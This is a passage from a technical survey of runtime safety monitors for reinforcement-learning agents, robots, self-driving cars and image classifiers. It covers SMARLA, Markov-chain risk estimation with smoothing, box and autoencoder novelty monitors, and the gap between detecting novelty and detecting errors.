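| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Highway Driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, the monitor predicted every violation long before it happened, and only about 1% of safe Cart-Pole runs caused a false alarm. Triggering the alarm on the forest's estimate instead of the upper end cut the false alarms in Cart-Pole from 11 to 2 and delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 49. With the lower end, there were no false alarms and the average alarm came at step 57.

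On the highway, the monitor missed 19 of 59 collisions. If the counts in the table follow the same rule, 40 of its 86 alarms were right, or 47%. Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall above 96% for this exercise after step 10, but these figures average the results for safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of each. Because 941 of the 1,000 runs were safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a weighted recall of 94.1%. They therefore also report a score that gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight. It levels off at about 85% on the highway, compared with 98% or 99% in the other two exercises.

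The highway alarms also came late. Zolfagharian and colleagues report that an average of 44.6% of the episode remained when the alarm was raised, but that was only about three steps, and in at least one run it was a single step. The researchers did not test a protective action, so the experiment does not show how many of the 40 collisions an alarm could have prevented.

They suspected the rows contained too little information, so they replaced the ones and zeros with the number of visits to each group. This raised the equal-weight score to 91.9% by step 20. Together with their other scores, this score implies that the monitor caught about 50 of the 59 collisions. False alarms rose from 46 to 67.

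Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the reasons for the lower highway score are not related to SMARLA, but the monitor's design was partly responsible. SMARLA's original rows left out the visit counts, and adding them back improved the score. The agent's limited view of the road may also explain part of the lower score.

### The effect of bucket width

The results also depend on the bucket width *d*. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried many widths for each exercise:

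| Exercise | Range with the highest accuracy | Width they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Mountain Car | 0.5 to 1,000 | 5 |
| Highway Driving, ones and zeros | 0.06 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Highway Driving, visit counts | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 |

With ones and zeros, which the Cart-Pole and Mountain Car monitors also used, accuracy dropped at widths outside these ranges because larger widths made the groups too coarse and smaller widths made too many groups. Within a range, monitors with different widths could do equally well on finished episodes but differ in how early they made accurate predictions, especially in Mountain Car. The right width depends on the agent, its environment and its reward, so developers have to repeat the search for every new agent.

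Visit counts caused a problem with very wide buckets. At widths of 0.9 or more on the highway, the forest was accurate on finished episodes, but in operation its estimate started every run above the alarm threshold and fell as safe runs continued. A likely reason is that with so few groups, the counts mostly record how long an episode has lasted. Collisions end episodes early, so every run looks like a collision at first. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore rejected any width whose initial estimate was above the threshold.

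The researchers compared the three alarm triggers, and thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, on the same 1,000 runs per exercise that produced the main results, so the figures for the settings they chose are probably slightly better than they would be on new runs. They do not say whether they used separate runs to choose the bucket width.

### What the test runs had in common

The training runs and the 1,000 new runs came from the same agent in the same simulator, with starting states chosen in the same way. This is the right way to measure how well a monitor works when conditions stay the same. Even then, by the rule of three, 99 detections without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. For Mountain Car, where the monitor detected all 132 violations, the limit is about 2.3%.

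The results do not measure how SMARLA would perform on a highway with denser traffic or with a heavier pole on the cart. Zolfagharian and colleagues could have run a modest test of such a change with the same simulators, for example by training the Cart-Pole monitor only on runs that started left of the centre and testing it on runs that started on the right.

### The confidence interval and missing data

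It may seem that the confidence interval would warn of unfamiliar conditions by getting wider. Zolfagharian and colleagues calculate the interval at step *t* as

X̄(*t*) ± 1.96 × σ/√*m*,

where X̄(*t*) is the average of the trees' estimates, σ is their standard deviation and *m* is the number of trees. They write that the actual probability of a violation has a 97.5% chance of being below the upper end.

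The formula does not support this. If a developer used 10,000 trees instead of 100, σ would stay about the same and √*m* would be ten times as large, so the interval would shrink to a tenth of its width without any new runs of the agent. The interval measures how close the average of these trees is to the average a much larger forest would give after training on the same episodes. If those episodes are misleading, all the trees can give the same wrong answer.

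The trees' disagreement partly reflects scarce data. Each tree trains on a different sample of the episodes, so if only one or two episodes visited a group, some trees have no example of it and may make a different prediction. But if no episode visited a group, the row has no entry for it, so an agent that enters that group changes neither the estimate nor the interval.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also define the upper and lower ends of the interval inconsistently. Their definition leaves out the factor of 1.96, which turns a 95% interval into one of about 68%. With 100 trees that each answer "safe" or "unsafe", the alarm would go off at about 41 "unsafe" answers with the factor and about 46 without it. Zolfagharian repeats both formulas in the thesis, so it is unclear which one produced the reported alarms.

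### How the authors defend the method

Zolfagharian and colleagues admit that "we cannot learn from what we have not observed". Their first defence is to assume that Q-value patterns from unsafe test episodes will recur in operation. The experiments support this for new runs under the same conditions, since the monitor could predict violations without having recorded the exact states. It remains an assumption for other conditions.

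Their second defence is that predicting known dangers is valuable in itself, and they add that safety standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices stress the need to do so. For example, carmakers know that a car can skid on a wet road, but they don't know when it will. If a monitor detects the early signs of hydroplaning, when water lifts the tyres off the road, the car can slow down while the driver or software still has control.

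This is a good argument for building such a monitor to catch known hazards, but it doesn't extend to unknown ones. The results for Cart-Pole and Mountain Car support it well. On the highway, where the danger was also known, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions.

For future work, they suggest retraining the forest to include newly visited groups. They also suggest collecting more unsafe episodes from late in the agent's training, when it behaves much like the finished agent but makes more mistakes.

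### Later monitors

No independent replication of SMARLA appears to have been published as of October 2026. Researchers have instead built other monitors for similar problems. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025) also start from the problem that a monitor's developers often have little access to a learned component's inner workings and training data. Briand also co-authored SMARLA.

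*OGAM* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that follow commands in ordinary language. A language model first reduces each command to a standard form, such as "move" with the objects "wine" and "wine rack". If testing found that combination unreliable, the monitor can issue a warning. Otherwise, it compares how the robot's attention moves between objects with a recording of a successful run. If there is no recording of the same command, the monitor uses one with the same action and as many of the same objects as possible, such as moving an apple to the wine rack. This assumes that moving an apple is similar enough to moving a wine bottle for the comparison to be valid.

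Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) address scarce data in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Their monitor uses a model of the system's states and the probabilities of moving between them. It stores each probability as a range, which starts at almost 0 to almost 1 and narrows as more recorded runs pass through the state. The monitor reports the highest risk that fits these ranges. The ranges stay wide in states that few runs have reached, so the monitor tends to overestimate the risk there.

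They compared this monitor, which uses ranges, with one that uses plain frequencies. In a simulation of two robots, the plain monitor underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the one with ranges almost always overestimated it. In an artificial system they built with regions that runs rarely reach, the plain monitor sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous runs.

Skurka and colleagues' monitor also did better than two monitors that learn from data without a model of the system. SMARLA is also this kind of monitor, but neither of the two used a random forest or Q-values as SMARLA does, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well SMARLA works. Skurka and colleagues' method needs more knowledge in advance, because developers have to list the system's states and the possible moves between them. When they withheld some of the variables in a simulated game of snakes and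 ladders, their monitor underestimated the risk in some runs. On the largest systems they tried, every monitor's estimates were far from the correct values.

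## Assigning probability to transitions never observed

SMARLA gives no weight to a group of states that its training runs never visited. Another kind of monitor estimates how likely the system is to enter such a group, even if it never did so in a test. It uses a Markov chain, which is a list of states, usually abstract ones, with the probability of each possible move between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

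From these probabilities, the monitor calculates *r*(*s*), the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *s*:

*r*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *r*(*s*′).

Here *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of *r* is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 once a run has ended safely.

ProbGuard, the monitor with the three stove conditions, works this way. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) presented its first version, using the example of a household robot that must not run a microwave with a fork inside. Two conditions (fork inside, microwave on) give four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task. In the chain learned from recorded runs, the risk from the starting state is 4%, just under the alarm threshold of 5%. Once the fork is inside, the risk is 34%, so the monitor intervenes before the robot switches the microwave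 on.

### Thirty plates

The difficult case is a move that the system could make but never made in a test. In an invented example, a robot clears plates from a table. It can put each plate in the cupboard, leave it on the table or set it down on a hot stove, which is unsafe. In tests with 30 plates, it put 21 in the cupboard, left 9 on the table and put none on the stove.

Frequency estimation divides the number of times a move occurred by the number of times it could have occurred. For the stove, this gives 0/30 = 0. The monitor then treats the move as impossible and gives no warning, however many plates the robot handles.

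Laplace smoothing adds a small constant α to the count of every permitted move. If the system left state *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times, went to state *j* on *n*ᵢⱼ of them, and has *k* permitted moves from *i*, the estimate is

*P*(*i*, *j*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + α) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*α).

With α = 1, the chance that a plate ends up on the stove is (0 + 1)/(30 + 3), or 1/33. If the robot clears ten plates in an evening, the chance that at least one ends up there is 1 − (32/33)¹⁰, or about 26%.

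The owner wants an alarm whenever the robot has less than a 90% chance of getting through the evening safely:

| Method | Risk per plate | Risk over ten plates | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency estimation | 0 | 0 | No |
| Smoothing with α = 1 | 3.0% | 26% | Yes |
| Smoothing with α = 0.1 | 0.3% | 3% | No |

The alarm goes off for any constant above about 0.32, and the 30 recordings give no reason to choose a value above or below that. Choosing 1 means assuming, before any test, that every way of dividing the probability among the three outcomes is equally plausible, while choosing 0.1 means expecting one outcome to dominate. That expectation may well suit a robot designed to put plates in cupboards, but it is a belief about the design and doesn't come from the recordings.

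More testing reduces the influence of the constant. With α = 1, the alarm would stop after 93 plates without an accident. But with 30 plates, by the calculation behind the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 9.5% per plate at 95% confidence, or 63% over ten plates. The estimates in all three rows of the table are well below that limit.

### The list of permitted moves

The makers also have to decide what counts as one move. If they list the stove's four rings as separate outcomes, each gets its own added count. The chance of the plate landing on a ring becomes 4/36, and the risk over ten plates rises from 26% to 69%, even though the robot and the recordings haven't changed.

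The list of permitted moves has even more influence in a state that no run visited, because every count there is zero and smoothing divides the probability equally among the moves. If one permitted move is unsafe, the estimated risk of the next move is one in three when the list has three moves and one in twenty when it has twenty. A monitor for the robotic mower could therefore estimate the risk on frozen grass without any frosty runs, but the estimate would only reflect how many moves somebody had written down. Without smoothing, Wang and Sun's algorithm would leave all the probabilities from such a state at zero, so the calculated risk of a later violation would also be zero.

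Smoothing, often described as the cautious choice, can raise or lower the estimated risk because it pulls the probabilities of all permitted moves towards equal shares. It raises the estimate for a danger that has never occurred. But if the system entered a state twice and went straight to disaster both times, frequency estimation gives a risk of 100%, while smoothing with α = 1 and three permitted moves gives 60%. Smoothing also assigns probability to escapes that were never observed, such as the robot taking the fork out of the microwave again.

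Wang and Sun have developers write two checks, one for which states make sense and one for which moves between them are possible. These checks keep the monitor from assigning probability to nonsensical states or impossible moves. If the second check wrongly excludes a move, smoothing gives that move no probability. The algorithm also counts a recorded move only if it passes the check, so the learned chain would give the excluded move a probability of zero even if testers had recorded a robot making it. It would be safer to treat such a recording as evidence that the check is wrong.

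A similar problem arises if developers build the set of states from the recordings alone. The chain then omits any unsafe state that no run reached, and no smoothing constant can add it. Wang and Sun avoid this by asking developers to list every state that makes sense, including those that testing missed. The proof in their 2026 revision also depends on this list, which gives the learned chain and the real system the same set of states.

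### Household robots

Wang and Sun tested their monitor on simulated household robots controlled by language models. They tried two responses to high risk. In one, the monitor stops the robot. In the other, called "reflect", the monitor gives the language model the current state and the reason for the warning, and asks it to reconsider. They compared both with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor with hand-written rules.

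| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop at 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop at 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Reflect at 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 10% prevents nearly all the unsafe runs, but the robot then finishes about one task in ten. Some of those stops were needless, because completions fell by 49 percentage points while only 40.6% of the unmonitored runs were unsafe. Even if every unsafe run had also completed its task, at least 8% of all runs would have finished safely had they not been stopped, apart from chance differences between the sets of runs.

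At a threshold of 50%, "reflect" was less safe than the hand-written rules and completed fewer tasks. At 10%, it was safer than the rules but still completed fewer tasks, so the choice between them depends on how bad an unsafe run is. Wang and Sun's summary gives 80.4% task completion for "reflect", but that figure is relative to the robot without a monitor. The robot completed 47.7% of its tasks with "reflect" and 59.4% without a monitor.

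The monitor is fast enough to use at runtime. Calculating the risk from scratch took about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, Wang and Sun calculated the risk for every state in advance, and looking it up took 5 to 29 milliseconds.

Wang and Sun learn a separate chain for each task or environment. This partly makes up for the chain's lack of memory, because a robot told to heat a fork and one told to clean the microwave can be in the same state with very different goals. But a new task has no chain, and smoothing within the chains for old tasks doesn't supply one. They suggest joining the chains into a larger model in which the choice of task is an action.

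### Simulated driving

For self-driving cars, Wang and Sun used seven scenarios, two involving collisions and five breaches of traffic law. One law requires the car to slow almost to a standstill within two time frames when it meets a yellow light with a stop line ahead. A plain Markov chain can't express this time limit, so Wang and Sun added a condition to each state that records whether the car had broken the law at any point in the last 100 frames.

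At a threshold of 30%, the monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. At 50%, it still predicted all seven, but one warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation, too late for any car to respond. At 70%, it predicted only one collision, 0.35 seconds ahead.

The perfect score at 30% is less impressive than it looks. For one of the collision scenarios, a left turn across oncoming traffic, Wang and Sun list the estimated risk in three typical states:

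| State of the car | Estimated risk of a collision |
|---|---|
| Nobody with right of way ahead, almost stationary | 47.2% |
| Nobody with right of way ahead, moving | 41.6% |
| Vehicle with right of way ahead, moving | 56.8% |

All three exceed 30%, so at that threshold the monitor raises the alarm even when the car is barely moving and the way is clear. It would do the same in a run that ended safely. At 50%, only the third state triggers the alarm, and the warning time falls from 23.87 to 1.76 seconds. The 2025 results include no false alarm rate for driving.

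A 42% chance of a crash on a clear road also cannot describe ordinary driving, because Wang and Sun used scenarios in which an earlier tool had already found violations. Searched runs overstate the danger of dry grass for the mower in much the same way. Wang and Sun suggest that the almost stationary car may have a higher risk than the moving one because something is hidden from view. Another possible reason is that it has more of the turn left to complete, since the estimate includes collisions at any later time.

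### How many observations are enough

Wang and Sun's monitor comes with a formula for how much data it needs. It concerns two numbers: ε, the largest acceptable error in the estimated risk, and δ, the acceptable chance of a larger error. The 2025 version requires the number of recorded moves out of each state to be at least

(2/ε²) ln(2/δ′) [¼ − (|½ − *q*| − ⅔ε)²],

where *q* is the observed share of one of the moves and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. In their example there are ten states, ε is 5 percentage points and δ is 1%. The system left one state 400 times, and its most common next move made up 20% of those. The formula requires about 1,087 moves, so the developers need to keep testing.

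In the fork example, the chain gives one move from the starting state a probability of 31/184, so the estimate probably came from about 184 observed moves from that state. The same calculation at the same precision would require about 890, several times as many.

The 2025 formula also has a mathematical gap. It limits the error in the probability of each single move, but Wang and Sun present it as limiting the error in the eventual risk, an error that can be much larger. Suppose a robot stands beside a hot stove (again with invented numbers). Each second, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of touching the stove and a 1 in 10,000 chance of walking away, and otherwise it does nothing. It is ten times as likely to touch the stove as to leave, so its risk of eventually touching the stove is 10/11, or about 91%.

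Testers record the robot for 200 seconds. In about 80% of such tests the robot does nothing, and smoothing with α = 1 then gives touching and leaving the same probability, 1/203. Each estimated probability for a single move is within one percentage point of the true value. At the precision used in Wang and Sun's example, their formula requires only 196 moves here, so testing could stop. But the monitor calculates an eventual risk of 50%, when the true risk is 91%.

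The proof in the 2026 revision closes this gap with a number *B*, which is large when the system can linger for a long time before its fate is settled:

error in eventual risk ≤ *B* × largest error in the probability of a single move.

For the robot by the stove, *B* is about 900. To know the eventual risk to within 5 points, the testers would have to estimate the probability of each move to within about 0.0055 points. That takes about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days, of recording. As printed, the 2026 rule would require far more, because it applies *B* twice, first to shrink the permitted error and again to multiply the number of moves. The guarantee holds, but the extra recording is unnecessary.

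The theorem behind the proof assumes that the developers know which moves are possible, though not how probable they are. This assumption is hard to avoid. If the testers did not know that the robot could touch the stove, 200 quiet seconds would fit a robot that never touches it just as well. It is reasonable to ask for a complete list of possible moves for a machine with a published wiring diagram, but such a list is much harder to produce for a language model that can attempt anything a person can describe. Wang and Sun also assume that the recorded moves are independent draws from fixed probabilities. They call this assumption idealized and defend it by starting each run with a fresh task and environment.

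Rare states increase the amount of data needed in another way. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, prove that the amount of data needed to learn a chain from one long recording necessarily depends on how quickly the effect of its starting state fades and how much of its time it spends in its rarest state. If that state takes up one step in 100,000, collecting 1,087 moves from it would take about 109 million steps. Their result is for chains that keep returning to every state, but a car that has crashed does not return to its earlier states.

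Testers can avoid much of this waiting by starting simulator runs in the rare state. Unlike a search for accidents, this does not bias the probabilities of moves from that state, as long as each run continues naturally and the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Skurka and colleagues use a version of this method, in which they look for runs where their monitor's estimate is still very uncertain and collect more data around them. In one simulation of two robots, they got an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In a simulation of an aircraft landing, the method made little difference.

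### Ranges instead of single numbers

Skurka and colleagues' monitor uses a range of probabilities for an unobserved move instead of a single value, and reports the highest risk consistent with its ranges. If the real probabilities are inside the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than that of an ideal monitor receiving the same sensor readings.

The developers must set how quickly the ranges narrow, by giving each starting range a "strength", measured in imaginary observations. After *N* real observations of a state, *k* of them followed by the move in question, each end of the range becomes

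new end = (strength × old end + *k*) / (strength + *N*).

The full method uses two strengths to react faster when new data contradict the old range, but one is enough for the plates. Suppose the range for the stove starts at 0.1% to 99.9%, with a strength of 2. After 30 plates without an accident, the upper end is 2 × 0.999/32, or about 6%. The highest risk over ten plates is then nearly half, so the monitor raises the alarm. The rules also permit a strength of zero. In that case, the range shrinks to exactly zero after the same 30 plates, and the monitor raises no alarm.

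The strength therefore has the same role as Laplace's constant. Ranges still have an advantage, because they push the estimate in the safe direction for every move, whereas smoothing pushes it towards equal probabilities. However, ranges take longer to compute. In one of the two-robot simulations, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with plain frequencies.

The method still needs a list of states and possible moves. Skurka and colleagues work out the moves from knowledge such as Newtonian physics. They prove that the ranges eventually converge on the true probabilities, but only if the list of states is right.

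### Outcomes that nobody listed

The robot might also drop a plate out of the window. If nobody thought of this, it is not among the three outcomes, so neither smoothing nor ranges give it any probability.

Laplace's original rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, handles only two outcomes. After *n* trials without a failure, it assigns a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) to failure on the next trial. After 30 plates without a failure, that is 1/32. Counting every bad outcome as a failure includes both the window and the stove, but someone still has to define failure in advance.

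In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed keeping one extra category open for anything new. If *N* observations have produced *t* different kinds of outcome, the next has a chance of

1/(*N* + *t* + 1)

of being of a new kind. The 30 plates produced two kinds, cupboard and table, so the chance is 1/33. This happens to equal the smoothed estimate for the stove, but here it covers the stove, the window and everything else that has not yet happened. When a new kind does occur, it joins the list and the extra category stays open for the next one.

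Oddly, for the same number of observations, De Morgan's rule gives a new outcome a lower probability when more kinds of outcome have been seen, because each kind adds to the denominator. Suppose the 30 plates had ended up in 20 different places, 14 of them only once. That robot seems very likely to use yet another place, and the Good–Turing estimate of a new one is 14/30, or 47%. De Morgan's rule gives 1/51, which is lower than for the robot that used only two places.

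In the 1992 essay "Predicting the Unpredictable", the statistician Sandy Zabell connected De Morgan's idea to a later theory in which only how often kinds repeat matters, not their names or the order of the observations. In the best-known rule from that theory, the chance of seeing a new kind after *N* observations is θ/(*N* + θ), where the user chooses θ. After 30 plates, that chance is 0.3% for θ = 0.1, about 3% for θ = 1 and 25% for θ = 10.

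The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. Under their approach, known as reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If the makers had estimated 70% for the cupboard and 30% for the table, and now reserve 4% for the window, the others become 67.2% and 28.8%. The approach does not determine how much probability to reserve for the new possibility.

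Some new kinds will also be harmless, such as a plate in the dishwasher. A monitor that based its alarm on any of these rules would therefore need to estimate what share of surprises are harmful.

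## Treating unfamiliar states as possibly unsafe

De Morgan's rule estimates how often something new will happen. A novelty monitor learns only from normal runs and raises an alarm whenever something new happens, without estimating how often that will be. SMARLA would ignore the new event. The novelty monitor doesn't need a list of possible outcomes, but it does need a way to measure how far a new state is from the recorded ones.

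### Boxes around a network's activity

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) presents a monitor for neural networks that classify images. Such a network assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label a frog as one or the other. The monitor tracks the numbers that the network's artificial neurons produce in a layer close to the output as it processes an image. This approach assumes that these numbers are similar for images of the same class but not for images of different classes.

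The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the values in the watched layer, keeping only the images that the network classified correctly.
2. For each class, divide the recorded values into clusters.
3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it. For each neuron, the box stores only the lowest and highest value in the cluster.
4. In operation, let the network name a class, then check the boxes for that class. If the new values are inside one of them, accept the answer. Otherwise, raise the alarm.

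Their small example has two neurons. For one class, five training inputs produce the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class and the values are (0.10, 0.30), the monitor raises the alarm. If they are (0.04, 0.39), it raises no alarm because both values are within the box, although no training input had high values on both neurons.

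The box accepts this empty corner because it stores a separate range for each neuron, not which values occurred together. With more neurons, there are far more empty corners. One network that Henzinger and colleagues used has a layer of 40 neurons, so a box around its values has 2⁴⁰ corners, or about 1.1 trillion, while the largest training sets had 60,000 images. The network may never produce most of these combinations, but the monitor accepts any that it does. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that values inside a box do not show that the input belongs to the class, although values outside the boxes are certainly unlike the recorded ones.

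Clustering removes some of the empty space. Suppose two neurons both have values between 0 and 0.1 for half of a class's examples, and between 0.9 and 1 for the other half. A single box would cover the whole square from 0 to 1, while two boxes would cover only 2% of it. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which cut off corners by limiting pairs of neurons. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more novelties than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

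Developers can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then accepts more novelties. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues prove that there are no false alarms once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. But recordings cannot confirm that the boxes have converged, because this depends on inputs that nobody has recorded.

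### Reconstruction error in a self-driving car

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, which monitors a self-driving car's camera images instead of the inside of its network. Its main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads reconstructs them well but reconstructs snowy roads badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the copy.

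To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the errors from normal driving. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold at

θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε),

where *F*(*x*) is the share of normal errors below *x* according to the curve. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames, so that one odd image does not set off the alarm.

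They tested it in a simulator with three driving networks on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven altered conditions with changing light, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The autoencoder with the highest detection rate at ε = 5% had these results:

| ε | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in sunshine | Share of alarms that were right in altered conditions |
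|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% of safe windows | 4.6% of windows | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% of safe windows | 0.2% of windows | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions alongside the 77% detection rate, but the detailed results give 4.6% for that setting. With three-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm per minute of driving in good weather. SelfOracle still did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier check that predicted 33% of the crashes and departures with a false alarm rate of 9.7% in altered conditions.

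The test favours a novelty monitor because Stocco and Calzana trained the driving networks to complete laps in sunshine without crashing, so danger came mainly with unfamiliar weather. Even so, almost three quarters of the alarms in altered conditions were false.

The results for individual driving networks help to explain this. Chauffeur handled the altered conditions best, leaving SelfOracle 121 crashes and departures to predict, compared with 209 for Epoch. SelfOracle's alarms were right 32% of the time for Epoch but only 20% for Chauffeur. Its autoencoder measures how strange the road looks, and snow looks equally strange whether or not the network can drive in it. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this limitation as the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is connected to the driving network only by being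 trained on the same images.

### Novelty and danger

The mower's makers could fit a novelty monitor to the 360 summer runs that ended safely. The table shows what it would do in four situations:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Dry grass far from the pond: correctly silent | Wet grass close to the pond: a miss |
| **Unfamiliar** | Mower A, whose tyres grip ice, on frost: a false alarm | Mower B, whose tyres slide on ice, on frost: a correct alarm |

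Wet grass close to the pond is familiar because the 360 training runs include 15 that crossed it and ended safely. Another 35 runs crossed it and ended in the water, but the makers left them out of the training data. The labelled monitor, which learned from all 400 runs, raises the alarm there.

Like any monitor built from the summer runs, the novelty monitor must give both mowers the same result on frost, so it is correct about only one of them.

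An image classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of photographs, which lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 38%. The network still recognised a cat in one of the brightened photographs, but it mistook a frog for a ship in an unaltered one. They argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors rather than novelty, which is only a proxy for them.

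To test how good a substitute it is, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, using labels that recorded which images were familiar. They tried it on 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or had been deliberately altered to fool the network.

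The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 11,000 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 91%. In a test with 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, the network makes 1,090 errors and the same detector catches only 100, or 9%. If unfamiliar images are rare in use, most errors are on familiar images, which the detector does not flag.

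Judging monitors by how well they detect novelty, rather than errors, can also lead developers to choose the wrong one. Of the six real monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor caught the largest share of the networks' errors but was not the best at detecting novelty. In a separate test, a simple version of the box monitor caught 75% of errors on average. When they drew the boxes around only the training images that the network had classified correctly, it caught 77%. About 68% of the alarms were correct in both cases.

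### Newer comparisons

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their novelty monitor raised the alarm if an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) or number of edges was outside the usual range for the training images. They compared it with a box monitor on 2,212 simulated images, and then on corrupted versions of those images. Figures in the table are percentages of the images in each test.

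| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by novelty monitor | Good results rejected by novelty monitor | Errors caught by box monitor | Good results rejected by box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Out of focus, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

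On the uncorrupted images, both monitors caught about a fifth of the errors, but the novelty monitor rejected more than twice as many good results. On the out-of-focus images, the novelty monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Frosted blur harmed the network nearly as much, yet the novelty monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors, presumably because its four measurements hardly changed. The box monitor rejected fewer good results in every row, but it always caught less than a quarter of the errors.

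A monitor that watches a network's internal values can miss unfamiliar inputs if the network never learned the features that set them apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain this limit in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so images of the two animals produced overlapping internal values. A monitor based on distances between these values rated a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The warehouse robot whose network has learned to ignore wet floors has the same problem.

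A model of the inputs avoids that overlap, but Li and colleagues show that even a perfect model of normal data may not be the best detector. In their example, normal readings are spread around 0 and unfamiliar ones are spread equally widely around 2. An accurate model of the normal readings assigns −2 and 2 the same probability. It rates a random unfamiliar reading as less likely than a random normal one about 86% of the time. A wrong model that places normal readings far below 0 assigns lower probabilities to higher readings, which raises the figure to 92%. The wrong model does better only because the unfamiliar readings happen to be higher, which can't be learned from the normal readings.

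A monitor can also score well by detecting a difficult kind of situation without detecting the failures within it. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on a network that plans a car's path. Errors in the planned heading were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so predicting them from the driving command alone scored 79.5% on the same scale, where guessing scores 50%. Within sharp turns, where heading errors were most common, every monitor did little better than guessing.

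*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor for object detectors that miss people while their internal features appear normal. The monitor compares those features with those of a general-purpose vision model, and learns from examples labelled by whether the detector missed someone. It can therefore catch failures even when the detector's features look familiar, but developers need recorded failures to train it.

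### Learning from safe examples only

Learning theorists call examples of what belongs in a category positive examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone. The learner has a list of candidate sets that includes the true one. It sees members of the true set one at a time, in any order, with repeats allowed, and every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the true set and never changes its answer again. This is called learning in the limit, and Zhu's theorem about software tests uses the same notion.

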